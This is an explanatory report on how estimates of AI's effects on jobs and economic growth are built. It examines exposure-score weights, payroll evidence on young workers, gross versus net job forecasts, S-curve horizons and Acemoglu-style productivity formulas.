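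People also use AI for some tasks that fail the halving test. About 3 per cent of Claude use is for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' labels put in E0. Mouchel and colleagues found more such cases when they compared their newer index with Anthropic's data. Of 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, their index put 304 in E0, even in the version fitted to this data. One was documenting patients' medical histories, which is part of a critical care nurse's job. AI can help with the writing even if the nurse spends most of the time on something else.

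### Work that AI has replaced

The evidence for replacement is clearest on online freelance platforms. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand there fell by 20 to 50 per cent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work rose. Translation therefore counts as affected under both the loosest and the strictest test.

The signs are weaker among employees. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of US workers with unemployment among the 30 per cent with no exposure. The gap has grown slightly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the increase is too small to distinguish from zero. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

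They did find that people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a 14 per cent lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the result is only just statistically significant. The young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to study. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate AI's effects from everything else happening in the economy. A low figure for replacement may mean that AI has replaced little work, or that researchers cannot yet detect what it has replaced.

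### The weight on software that nobody has built

The 2023 scores are still widely used. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) argues that policy analyses rely on them even though the scores describe particular AI systems at a particular moment. Mouchel and colleagues used their newer index to test how much the results depend on choices such as the weight.

They kept the halving test and the four classes, but assumed a chatbot from 2026 that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software. Seven AI models from six developers, all free to download, labelled each of O\*NET's 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Each model received up to five relevant passages from news articles and research abstracts, and six survey ratings of working conditions in the occupation. It had to divide the task into two to five parts and base the label on the parts that take up most of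 the worker's time.

Mouchel and colleagues combined the seven sets of labels in two ways. One is a plain average. The other gives more weight to the models whose labels best match Anthropic's records of Claude use, and about half of the weight goes to the model that gives the lowest scores.

The new labels differ from the 2023 ones mostly in E2 and E3. In 2023 GPT-4 put 13.5 per cent of tasks in E1 and 41.4 per cent in E2 or E3. Six of the seven new models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did, but they put only 12 to 24 per cent in E2 or E3. The weight therefore affects the 2023 scores much more. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with exposure above 50 per cent.

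| Weight | 2023 scores | New index, plain average | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 scores, changing only the weight raises the number of highly exposed workers from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. The count more than triples between weights of 0.25 and 0.5, probably because the higher weight lets occupations pass 50 per cent exposure with fewer tasks in E1. Under the formula, an occupation with no tasks in E0 needs more than a third of its tasks in E1 to pass 50 per cent at a weight of 0.25, but only one task in E1 at a weight of 0.5.

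The weight also determines whether the new index gives a higher or lower count of exposed workers than the 2023 scores. Both versions of the index give a higher count with a weight of 0 and a lower count with a weight of 1. A reader who saw only one row could conclude that the 2023 scores were too low or too high, depending on the row.

At a weight of 0.5, the 36.2 million workers are 28 per cent of the total, while Eloundou and colleagues reported 19 per cent in their 2023 study. At least part of this difference is probably because Mouchel and colleagues used GPT-4's labels, whereas Eloundou and colleagues based their main results on human labels.

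At a weight of 0.5, the plain average gives 39 million highly exposed workers with the passages, the survey ratings and the instruction to divide up the task, and 69 million without them. The occupations that count as highly exposed also change, so a retraining programme for these workers would include different people depending on which index it used. In the version fitted to Claude use, paralegals' exposure rises from 53 to 86 per cent, while court reporters' exposure falls from 96 to 21 per cent.

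### Can data settle the weight?

Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the weight given to unbuilt software, because that weight depends on a judgement about what the index is for. Unbuilt software should get no weight in an index of what AI can speed up today, and full weight in an index of AI's eventual potential.

But data can help once somebody has said what exposure is supposed to predict. Suppose it should predict whether people use AI for a task at all. In Mouchel and colleagues' data, Claude is used at least some of the time for about 19 per cent of the tasks that GPT-4 put in E1, compared with about 15 per cent of those in E2. E2 tasks are about 0.8 times as likely as E1 tasks to show any use, which suggests giving them a weight of 0.8.

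If exposure is meant to predict how much people use AI for a task, the weight on E2 tasks should match their use relative to E1 tasks. According to Anthropic, E1 tasks account for 68 per cent of Claude use and E0 tasks for 3 per cent, which leaves 29 per cent for E2 tasks. There are about three times as many E2 tasks as E1 tasks, so the average E2 task gets about 0.14 times as much use as the average E1 task. With a weight of 0.14, the 2023 scores would give fewer than 10.5 million highly exposed workers, compared with more than 61.5 million with a weight of 0.8.

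A third approach is to choose the weight that makes occupations' exposure correlate best with their observed AI use. For the 2023 scores, the best of the five weights in the table is 0.5, with a correlation of 0.64, but 0.25 is almost as good, at 0.63. For the version of the new index fitted to Claude use, the best weight is 0.25.

All three calculations rely on one company's users and measure use rather than time saved, but they still show that the claim is too strong. Data can settle how much weight to give unbuilt software only after someone has chosen the estimate's purpose. An agency planning ten years of retraining has good reason to give it more weight than an economist trying to explain last year's wages would.

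The weight is hard to determine largely because "software could be developed" has no date. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by asking whether, by the end of 2028, workers will be able to buy software that halves the time a given task takes at equal quality. When the date arrives, they can time people doing the task with and without the software. Until then, the weight for each task is the probability that the answer will be yes. If forecasters give an average probability of 30 per cent for a large set of E2 tasks, and 30 per cent of those tasks pass the test, then 0.3 was the right weight for that set and that date.

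The 2023 labels allow a rough test of this idea. The instructions for E2 listed three things that added software might do: summarise documents longer than 2,000 words, find up-to-date facts online and search an organisation's own records. In their 2026 instructions, Mouchel and colleagues count web research as an ordinary chatbot ability and drop the 2,000-word limit, but searches of an organisation's internal systems remain in E2.

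The record is more mixed for individual tasks. Of the 7,641 occupation-task pairs that GPT-4 put in E2 in 2023, the fitted version of the new index puts 18 per cent in E1. Another 41 per cent still need added software or image tools, and the remaining 41 per cent are in E0. If these labels are right, a 2023 estimate of what a general-purpose chatbot could do three years later should have given E2 tasks a weight of about 0.18. That weight would have been too low for an estimate covering all software, since some of the specialised tools may exist by now. However, the labels are judgements by AI models, which often disagree with one another, and nobody timed any workers.

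Field experiments suggest that timing workers would give lower figures than asking labellers to imagine a tool's effect. Halving the time for a task means doubling output per hour, but the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review found gains of only 15 to 30 per cent, which correspond to time savings of 13 to 23 per cent. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and an average can hide some tasks whose time was halved.

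Whoever writes a question that specifies a date must still choose the date and decide whether the software only has to be on sale or firms must have installed it. But readers can see these choices in the question's wording, whereas a weight of 0.5 is easy to overlook.

With the 2023 scores, raising from 0 to 1 the weight on software that has not yet been built multiplies the share of US workers counted as highly exposed by 13.5, from about 4 to 57 per cent. Lowering the cut-off from half of an occupation's tasks to a tenth multiplies the share of workers counted as affected by 4.2, an increase of 61 percentage points. For computer vision, dropping the cost test roughly quadruples the share of pay counted as affected, but adds only 1.2 percentage points.

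## Job losses by when, and compared with what?

Turning a count of jobs that AI could affect into a forecast of job losses requires an end date and a baseline to measure the losses from. Many exposure studies have no baseline and no firm date. *GPTs are GPTs* gives no date, and the 2013 Oxford study suggests only that automation might take a decade or two. Other forecasts name 2025 or 2030, and journalists put them in the same chart as the exposure studies.

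Economists also compare predictions that cover different periods. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) illustrates the disagreement about AI with two predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. The two probably disagree, but one prediction is about unemployment in the next few years and the other is about productivity over a decade, so the numbers don't show by how much. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the same people to forecast the same quantities for 2030 and 2050.

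### The same forecast at year 5 and year 30

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. A graph of this looks like a stretched letter S. Suppose that AI eventually automates 40 per cent of jobs, that half of this has happened by year 15, and that the growth rate is 0.3 a year. The share of jobs automated after *t* years is then

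$$A(t) = \frac{40\%}{1 + e^{-0.3(t-15)}}.$$

At year 5 the exponent is 3, and *e*³ is about 20, so the share is 40 per cent divided by 21, or roughly 2 per cent. It is 20 per cent at year 15 and almost 40 per cent at year 30. Three people who accept this curve could therefore publish forecasts of 2, 20 and 40 per cent by choosing different years. The exact date matters most around year 15, when the share rises by about 3 percentage points a year.

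The table compares this curve with a second one, which has the same growth rate but levels off at 10 per cent and reaches its midpoint at year 10.

| Year | Jobs automated, if the share levels off at 40% | Jobs automated, if it levels off at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| 15 | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| 20 | 32.7% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 39.6% | 10.0% |

The two curves are indistinguishable at year 5, although one ends four times as high as the other. Small effects in the first few years are therefore weak evidence against a forecast of large effects later, but much stronger evidence against a forecast of large effects within those years, such as the early end of Amodei's range.

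### Jobs lost and jobs gained

The simplest baseline is the number of jobs that exist today. Even with that baseline, a forecaster can report either the gross loss or the net change after counting new jobs.

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecasts that 92 million jobs will disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million new ones will appear, a net gain of 78 million. The new jobs equal 14 per cent of today's employment and the lost ones about 8 per cent. The report adds the two and calls the total "job disruption" of 22 per cent. A journalist could accurately report that 22 per cent of jobs face disruption, that 8 per cent will disappear or that employment will grow by 7 per cent.

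The World Economic Forum attributes the changes to technology, the green transition, the economy and demographics together, so none of these figures is an estimate of AI's effect alone. The growing occupations include care workers and farmworkers. Isolating AI's effect would require comparing employment in 2030 with what it would have been without AI. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed attribute only about half of one projected fall in labour force participation to AI.

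McKinsey's 2017 range of 400 to 800 million jobs lost by 2030 is also a gross figure for the whole world. It is four to nine times the World Economic Forum's 92 million. Both forecasts end in 2030, but McKinsey's covers about 13 years and the Forum's covers five. McKinsey's average is 31 to 62 million jobs a year, about two to three times the Forum's 18 million. These averages assume a steady pace, but on an S-curve most of the losses could come in the later years. The sources also differ. According to FM magazine's *The future of jobs*, the Forum's figures come from a survey of more than 1,000 employers and cover only formal jobs.

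Past technologies offer some guide to the balance between job losses and gains. *Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) reviews 127 studies of rich countries since the 1980s and distinguishes three effects: machines replace workers, new technology creates jobs directly, and higher productivity raises real incomes, so people buy more and firms hire more. More of the studies support the two job-creating effects than support replacement. But the review counts studies rather than jobs, and it does not conclude that the net effect is positive. Many of the studies found that low-skilled and manufacturing workers lost out.

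Whether the gross or net figure is better depends on its use. A government planning retraining needs the gross figure, because a new job for a care worker in one country does not help a clerk who has lost her job in another. A finance ministry forecasting income tax needs the net figure.

### Shrinking occupations in growing firms

A firm can lose some jobs and gain others. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied this using CVs and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. They used language models to find employees who had built AI applications, such as a system for forecasting credit risk, and matched each application to similar tasks in O\*NET. This let them measure how exposed each occupation was to AI in each firm.

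Firms that adopt AI may have been growing anyway, so Hampole and colleagues looked at the companies from which a firm usually hires. If those companies employ more AI specialists, some of those specialists will end up at the firm for reasons that have little to do with its own prospects. They used this variation to estimate the effects of AI over the following five years.

Three effects pull in different directions:

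- When the average exposure of an occupation's tasks is one standard deviation higher, the occupation's share of the firm's employment falls by about 14 per cent.
- When exposure is more concentrated in a few tasks, by one standard deviation, the share rises by about 8 per cent, because workers can move their effort to the tasks that AI leaves alone.
- When the firm uses AI more, again by one standard deviation, its total employment grows by about 6 per cent, because higher productivity lets it sell more.

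Suppose a firm has 100 employees, ten of them credit analysts, and only the first and third effects apply. The analysts' share falls from 10 to 8.6 per cent while the firm grows to 106 people, which leaves about nine analysts and 97 others. The number of analysts has fallen by 15 per cent relative to the number of other employees, even though the firm has six more jobs than before.

The 6 per cent increase in employment cannot be applied to the economy as a whole, because the firm may have won its extra customers from rivals, which then employ fewer people. Hampole and colleagues also subtract changes common to all firms in each year, to remove the effects of events such as the recovery from the financial crisis. This also removes any nationwide effect of AI, and they acknowledge that their estimates cannot directly give an aggregate figure. In their abstract, they nonetheless describe AI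 as raising "overall employment across all occupations", which holds at most for the firms that use it.

Measuring against the average also shows losses in jobs with hardly any exposure to AI. Food preparation's estimated share of employment, for example, falls by 2 per cent because its employers rarely use AI and so grow more slowly than firms that do. The data end in 2023, so nearly all of these results concern AI from before the chatbots.

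### What "a 13 per cent relative decline" means

The best-known evidence on chatbots and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which reported "a 13 percent relative decline in employment" among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. People often take this to mean that 13 per cent of young workers' jobs disappeared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure scores, with the usual weight of 0.5 on software not yet built, and tracked how many people of each age worked in each group. The 13 per cent figure comes from comparing young workers in the most exposed occupations with those in the least exposed, after removing changes that affected a whole firm. If a firm cut its young staff by a tenth at every level of exposure,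 that cut would add nothing to the estimate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated the figure to 16 per cent in November 2025. In August 2026 they switched to a simpler measure that involves no adjustment for firms. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of young workers in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent. In the three less exposed groups it rose by about 10 per cent. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have grown by 10 per cent too, so their actual employment, as a share of that level, is

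$$\frac{1 - 0.11}{1 + 0.10} = 0.81,$$

a shortfall of 19 per cent. Anyone following the headlines would have seen 13, then 16, then 19 per cent. By the new measure throughout, the shortfall went from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. It did grow, but part of the apparent rise comes from the change of method.

The same payroll data give very different figures with other groups and baselines, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in the 2026 revision.

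| Workers | Baseline | Change by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed occupations | Growth of less exposed occupations, same age | −19% |
| Aged 22–25, more exposed occupations | Their own number in November 2022 | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | Their own number in November 2022 | −1.9% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | Their own number in November 2022 | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | Their own number in November 2022 | +6% |

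The third row follows from the earlier figures. About 57 per cent of the young workers started in the more exposed occupations, so an 11 per cent fall there reduced the age group's employment by roughly 6 points, and growth in the other occupations offset about 4 of those points. Even the last row is not a national figure, because the sample includes only firms that were ADP clients throughout, and firms that survive tend to grow faster.

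A relative decline can't be converted into a total number of jobs lost without knowing what happened to the comparison group. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones. If ten move from the first group to the second, the groups become 90 and 110, a shortfall of 18 per cent, even though all 200 people still have jobs. Each move counts twice because it shrinks the exposed group and enlarges the comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often people switch between groups, but newcomers who start in a less exposed occupation because they can't get into an exposed one would have the same effect. This is a real possibility because the gap comes from reduced hiring, not from young workers leaving or losing exposed jobs more often than before.

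The comparison can also fail in the other direction, when AI eliminates jobs in the less exposed group. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, describe a firm with one skilled worker, whose job is exposed to AI, and two less skilled workers, whose jobs are less exposed. AI does a third of the skilled worker's tasks, she uses the time to do some of the others' work, and the firm lets one of them go. In US data, they found that unemployment between 2022 and early 2025 rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. The gap probably reflects other differences between the two groups, such as education, rather than a protective effect of AI exposure.

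Education also affects the estimate for young workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. If graduates' jobs are struggling because the pandemic damaged young people's education, the smaller figure is better because it excludes that damage. But if they are struggling because AI is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

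The starting date is another choice of baseline. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, and their relative position peaked in mid-2020. Since that peak, young workers in the most exposed occupations have lost about 30 points relative to those in the least exposed. The loss is about 17 points when measured from 2018 and 2019, close to the 18 points lost since November 2022. A return to normal after the pandemic therefore doesn't explain the recent decline.

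The size of the gap outside ADP's clients is less certain. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. Young people in exposed office jobs have clearly fallen behind their peers, but the national figure may be much smaller than 19 per cent.

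### Firms that use chatbots and firms that don't

If chatbots are causing the decline, it should be steeper in firms that use them. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in Denmark by linking survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. They followed 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and journalists, until December 2024.

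Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among similar non-adopters from the change among adopters since chatbots arrived. If hours rise by 3 per cent in both groups, the estimated effect is zero. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were very close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' jobs more than other workplaces had.

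This is good evidence against the simplest story, that firms introduce chatbots and then hire fewer juniors, at least up to the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence about AI's total effect, because workers at the non-adopting firms used AI too. About 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots for work even where their employer did nothing to promote them, and encouragement roughly doubled that share. If the effect on jobs is proportional to the share of workers who use chatbots, comparing the two kinds of workplace would capture only about half of the effect. The comparison would also miss any firm that stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to do their work soon, or because a rival with better AI had taken its customers.

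American data weakly suggest the opposite. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not identify which firms use AI, but they found that employment of exposed young workers fell most in the states where people use Claude most. This is weaker evidence than the Danish comparison of workplaces because states differ in many other ways.

The horizon matters here too. If the S-curve that ends at 40 per cent starts with the release of ChatGPT, AI would have automated only 0.8 per cent of jobs by the end of 2024, two years later. A study that rules out effects above 2 per cent could not reject that curve, although losses should show up earlier in highly exposed occupations than in the average one. Humlum and Vestergaard themselves expect work to change well before pay and hours do. Most chatbot users in their survey said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

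### The whole labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale looks at the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share in the most exposed occupations should fall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which presents these results, reports that the labour market was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

This approach covers everyone and does not depend on knowing which firms use AI, but changes in small groups hardly affect its results. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and 57 per cent of them started in the more exposed occupations. An 11 per cent fall among the young workers in those occupations amounts to at most 0.6 per cent of all jobs, spread over many occupations. The Budget Lab's finding of a stable occupational mix is therefore compatible with the decline among young workers.

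The occupational mix also would not show a loss that affects all occupations equally. If every occupation shrank by 5 per cent, each would keep its share of the total. Detecting such a loss requires comparing total employment with an estimate of what it would have been without AI. AI reaches the whole economy, so there is no unaffected group to compare against, and any economy-wide estimate depends partly on a model or a forecast. The payroll data do rule out a large fall in total employment, from any cause, among ADP's clients up to mid-2026.

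On the S-curve, moving the horizon from year 5 to year 30 raises the share of jobs automated by 38 percentage points, a 21-fold increase. The decline in the number of young workers in exposed occupations is 1.7 times as large, or 8 percentage points larger, when they are compared with less exposed peers instead of with their own past numbers. The World Economic Forum forecasts a gross loss of 92 million jobs but a net gain of 78 million, and no factor can describe a change from a loss to a gain.

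## Why do growth forecasts differ so widely?

Published estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of more than 400, even though the lowest and highest both cover roughly the next ten years. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates, ranging from Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to 30 points from a model built by the research group Epoch AI. Twelve are below 3 points, and the other two come from models in which AI eventually does all the work that people do.

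Several of the low estimates use the same formula with different inputs, so it is fairly easy to see why they differ.

### Acemoglu's formula

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on individual tasks to the output of the whole economy. Suppose a task accounts for 1 per cent of GDP and AI makes it 10 per cent cheaper. The economy then needs 0.1 per cent fewer resources for the same output, and can use what it saves to produce more. Adding this up over all the tasks that AI affects gives

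$$\text{gain in TFP} \approx \text{share of GDP in affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving}.$$

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, puts the affected tasks at about 4.6 per cent of US GDP and the average saving at 14.4 per cent:

$$4.6\% \times 14.4\% = 0.66\%.$$

This is the ten-year total, or about 0.07 points a year. The theorem is only an approximation, because a large saving also changes how much people spend on each task, but the error hardly matters for a gain this small.

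Each of the two numbers is a product. The 4.6 per cent is the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI (19.9 per cent) times the share of those tasks worth automating (23 per cent). The 14.4 per cent is the saving in labour costs (27 per cent) times labour's share of the cost of these tasks, which is a little over half. Acemoglu's first draft put labour's share at 57 per cent, which gives a total of 0.71 per cent, and other economists mostly start from that version.

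The 19.9 per cent depends on how one reads the scores that Eloundou and colleagues gave to tasks. They sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do (none, up to 50 per cent, 50 to 90 per cent, 90 to 99 per cent, or all of it) and scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, explains that Acemoglu read these scores as shares of the work. The middle category, defined as 50 to 90 per cent, has a score of 0.5, so on this reading AI could do exactly half of each task in it. Acemoglu counts only tasks of which AI could do more than half, and therefore leaves this category out. Arnon follows the original definitions more closely by including it, with a weight of 70 per cent, and gets 40 per cent of GDP instead of 20.

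Svanberg and colleagues estimated the 23 per cent figure for computer vision, at prices from around 2023. Acemoglu applies it to AI in general over ten years. This is doubtful, because a bakery that wants to inspect its ingredients needs a purpose-built camera system, while a translator can use an existing chatbot.

The 27 per cent is the average of the results of two experiments. In one, professionals wrote documents 40 per cent faster with ChatGPT, and in the other, customer service agents with an AI assistant became 14 per cent more productive. Acemoglu suspects that such tasks are easier for AI than most. When he assumes smaller savings on tasks that are hard for AI to learn, his estimate of the ten-year gain falls to less than 0.53 per cent.

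### From 0.07 to 0.68 points

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use different inputs in the same formula and get a gain almost ten times as large. The table changes one input at a time, starting from the values in Acemoglu's first draft and keeping labour's share at 57 per cent.

| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Gain per year after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.07 points |
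| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 0.21 points |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 0.46 points |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 0.68 points |

The three changes multiply the estimate by about 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5. Applying them in a different order would change how many points each one adds, but not these factors.

The biggest change is in exposure. The 60 per cent figure comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require rather than their tasks. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this figure is not a share of GDP, but assume that the share of GDP would be similar. The factor of three therefore reflects a different definition of exposure and a guess about how to convert it into a share of GDP.

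Aghion and Bunel object that Acemoglu's figure for the share worth automating, 23 per cent, does not allow for AI getting cheaper. They apply one estimate, that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, to Svanberg and colleagues' projections and get a share of about 50 per cent within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would be 80 per cent. The objection is fair, although engineering costs limit how far cheaper computing can raise the share for vision systems. For language models, which firms can often use with little engineering, even 50 per cent may be too low.

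The larger saving in labour costs comes from a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56 per cent faster. Acemoglu left it out because the task was too narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel also seem to use the customer service agents' later gain of 25 per cent rather than 14 per cent, since 56, 40 and 25 average 40, while 56, 40 and 14 average 37. Both papers treat productivity gains as cost savings, which slightly overstates the savings, since a 25 per cent gain in output per hour saves only 20 per cent of the time.

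Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year when they use the lowest value they find plausible for every input, and 1.24 when they use the highest. They also estimate from history that AI should add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth if it is comparable to earlier technologies. Labour productivity in Europe grew 1.3 points a year faster during the spread of electricity in the 1920s than before the First World War. In the United States, it grew 0.8 points a year faster from 1996 to 2007, as computers and the internet spread, than in the decade before. Karger and colleagues list Aghion and Bunel's estimates as a range for TFP with 1.3 at the top, but that figure comes from the comparison with electricity and is for labour productivity.

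The choice of period can also change the annual rate, even when the inputs are almost the same. According to Cunningham's summary, economists at the International Monetary Fund applied the percentages Acemoglu used for the United States (19.9, 23 and 27 per cent) to Europe, but over five years. They expect a total gain of about 1 per cent, or 0.2 points a year. Spread over ten years, the same gain would be 0.1 points a year, close to Acemoglu's figure.

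### Slow adoption and links between industries

Arnon's estimate, for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, adds the speed of adoption to the formula. With 40 per cent of GDP exposed, 23 per cent of that worth automating, a saving of 25 per cent and Acemoglu's original labour share, the gain is

$$0.40 \times 0.23 \times 0.25 \times 0.57 = 1.3\%.$$

Arnon expects the affected share of GDP to rise over two decades from just under 10 per cent to about 15 per cent, partly because the exposed industries are growing faster than the rest, and the saving to rise eventually to 40 per cent. With those numbers the formula gives a TFP gain of 3.4 per cent. But firms take decades to adopt a technology. After the first ten years of earlier technologies, such as personal computers, 40 to 50 per cent of workers were using them. Arnon therefore expects TFP to be only 1.5 per cent higher by 2035, nearly 3 per cent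 higher by 2055 and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075.

The yearly gain peaks at about 0.2 points in the early 2030s and then fades to a little under 0.04 points. The same projection therefore gives an annual figure of 0.2, 0.15 or 0.04 points, depending on whether one quotes the peak, the first-decade average or the long run. The first-decade average is close to the 0.1 points a year that the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add to TFP growth over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

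OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) adapt the formula to individual industries in *Miracle or Myth?* and estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years. They assume that AI cuts the cost of a task by 30 per cent. Using this figure in Acemoglu's formula instead of 27 per cent raises the estimate only from 0.070 to 0.078 points. Even if the 30 per cent applies to all of a task's costs, not just labour, the result is 0.14 points. The rest of the difference must come from how widely firms use AI and from links between industries.

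Two of these links have opposite effects on growth. When AI makes legal and financial services cheaper, it also lowers costs for the factories that buy them, which raises the total gain. But people may not buy much more of a service when it gets cheaper, so its share of spending can shrink, and further progress in it then adds less to overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Suppose AI raises productivity by 2 per cent a year in half of the economy and does nothing for the other half. At first this adds 1 percentage point to overall growth. If the improved half becomes so cheap that it shrinks to 40 per cent of spending, the same progress adds only 0.8 points. The effect is weaker if AI improves many industries at once, so Filippucci and colleagues get larger gains in a scenario where AI also controls robots and can help with manual work. An updated paper, *Aggregate Productivity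 Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), raises the upper end of the estimates to 0.9 points.

The OECD team also reports its 2024 estimate as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. The forecast is the same, but these figures are about one and a half times as large because labour productivity includes the effect of extra equipment.

Mixing up these units and periods makes disagreements look larger than they are. The OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points for highly exposed countries. Karger and colleagues contrast this with Arnon's long-run figure of less than 0.04 points, which makes the OECD range look 10 to 33 times as large. But Arnon's figure is for the period after firms have finished adopting AI, while the OECD range is for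 labour productivity over the next decade. For TFP over that decade, Arnon's figure is 0.15 points and the OECD's is roughly 0.3 to 0.9, two to six times as much.

One of the larger figures in Cunningham's list, 2.5 points from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, is mostly an assumption. The economists took a 1.5-point increase in productivity growth from earlier studies, including one by Goldman Sachs, and calculated that output would be almost 30 per cent higher after ten years. Their work shows what would follow if the earlier studies were right, and is not independent evidence that AI will raise productivity that much.

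### The same gain in points, per cent and dollars

Economists who agree on the size of a gain can still make it look small or large by how they present it. The table uses a US economy of $30 trillion, the size implied by Goldman Sachs's statement that a 15 per cent gain is worth $4.5 trillion a year. For simplicity, it assumes that the gain builds up evenly, that output rises by the same percentage as TFP and that the economy doesn't grow for other reasons.

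| Form | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Extra growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |
| Extra output in the tenth year | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| The same in dollars | $210 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| Extra output added up over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $11.2 trillion |

If a newspaper reported Acemoglu's estimate as $1.2 trillion and Aghion and Bunel's as "less than one percentage point", most readers would probably mistake Acemoglu's for the more optimistic one.

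Levels and rates are also easy to confuse. When the first draft of Acemoglu's paper came out, Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out that the 0.71 per cent was a ten-year total, not an addition to annual growth. A reader who missed this would overstate the estimate tenfold.

Compounding makes dollar figures for fast growth enormous, but they add no information to the growth rates behind them. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) converts forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 per cent to annual growth into a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. A $30 trillion economy growing by 2 per cent a year reaches $37 trillion after ten years, while one growing by 32 per cent reaches about $480 trillion. The difference in the tenth year is less than half a quadrillion dollars, so the published figure probably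 adds up several years.

### Models of explosive growth

In Acemoglu's formula, AI raises growth only until firms use it for every task where it is profitable. After that, output stays higher than it would have been, but it stops growing faster. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this pattern to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. The paper calls AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question, because a technology that speeds up innovation can raise growth for much longer.

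An earlier estimate by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, which Cunningham summarises, includes both a one-off gain and lasting growth. They suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that these workers account for 60 per cent of the economy, which gives a one-off gain of 18 per cent. This calculation follows the logic of Acemoglu's formula but does not test which tasks are worth automating. They then add one percentage point a year of lasting growth from faster innovation. After 20 years, this extra growth has raised output by about 22 per cent, which is more than the one-off gain, and its effect keeps increasing.

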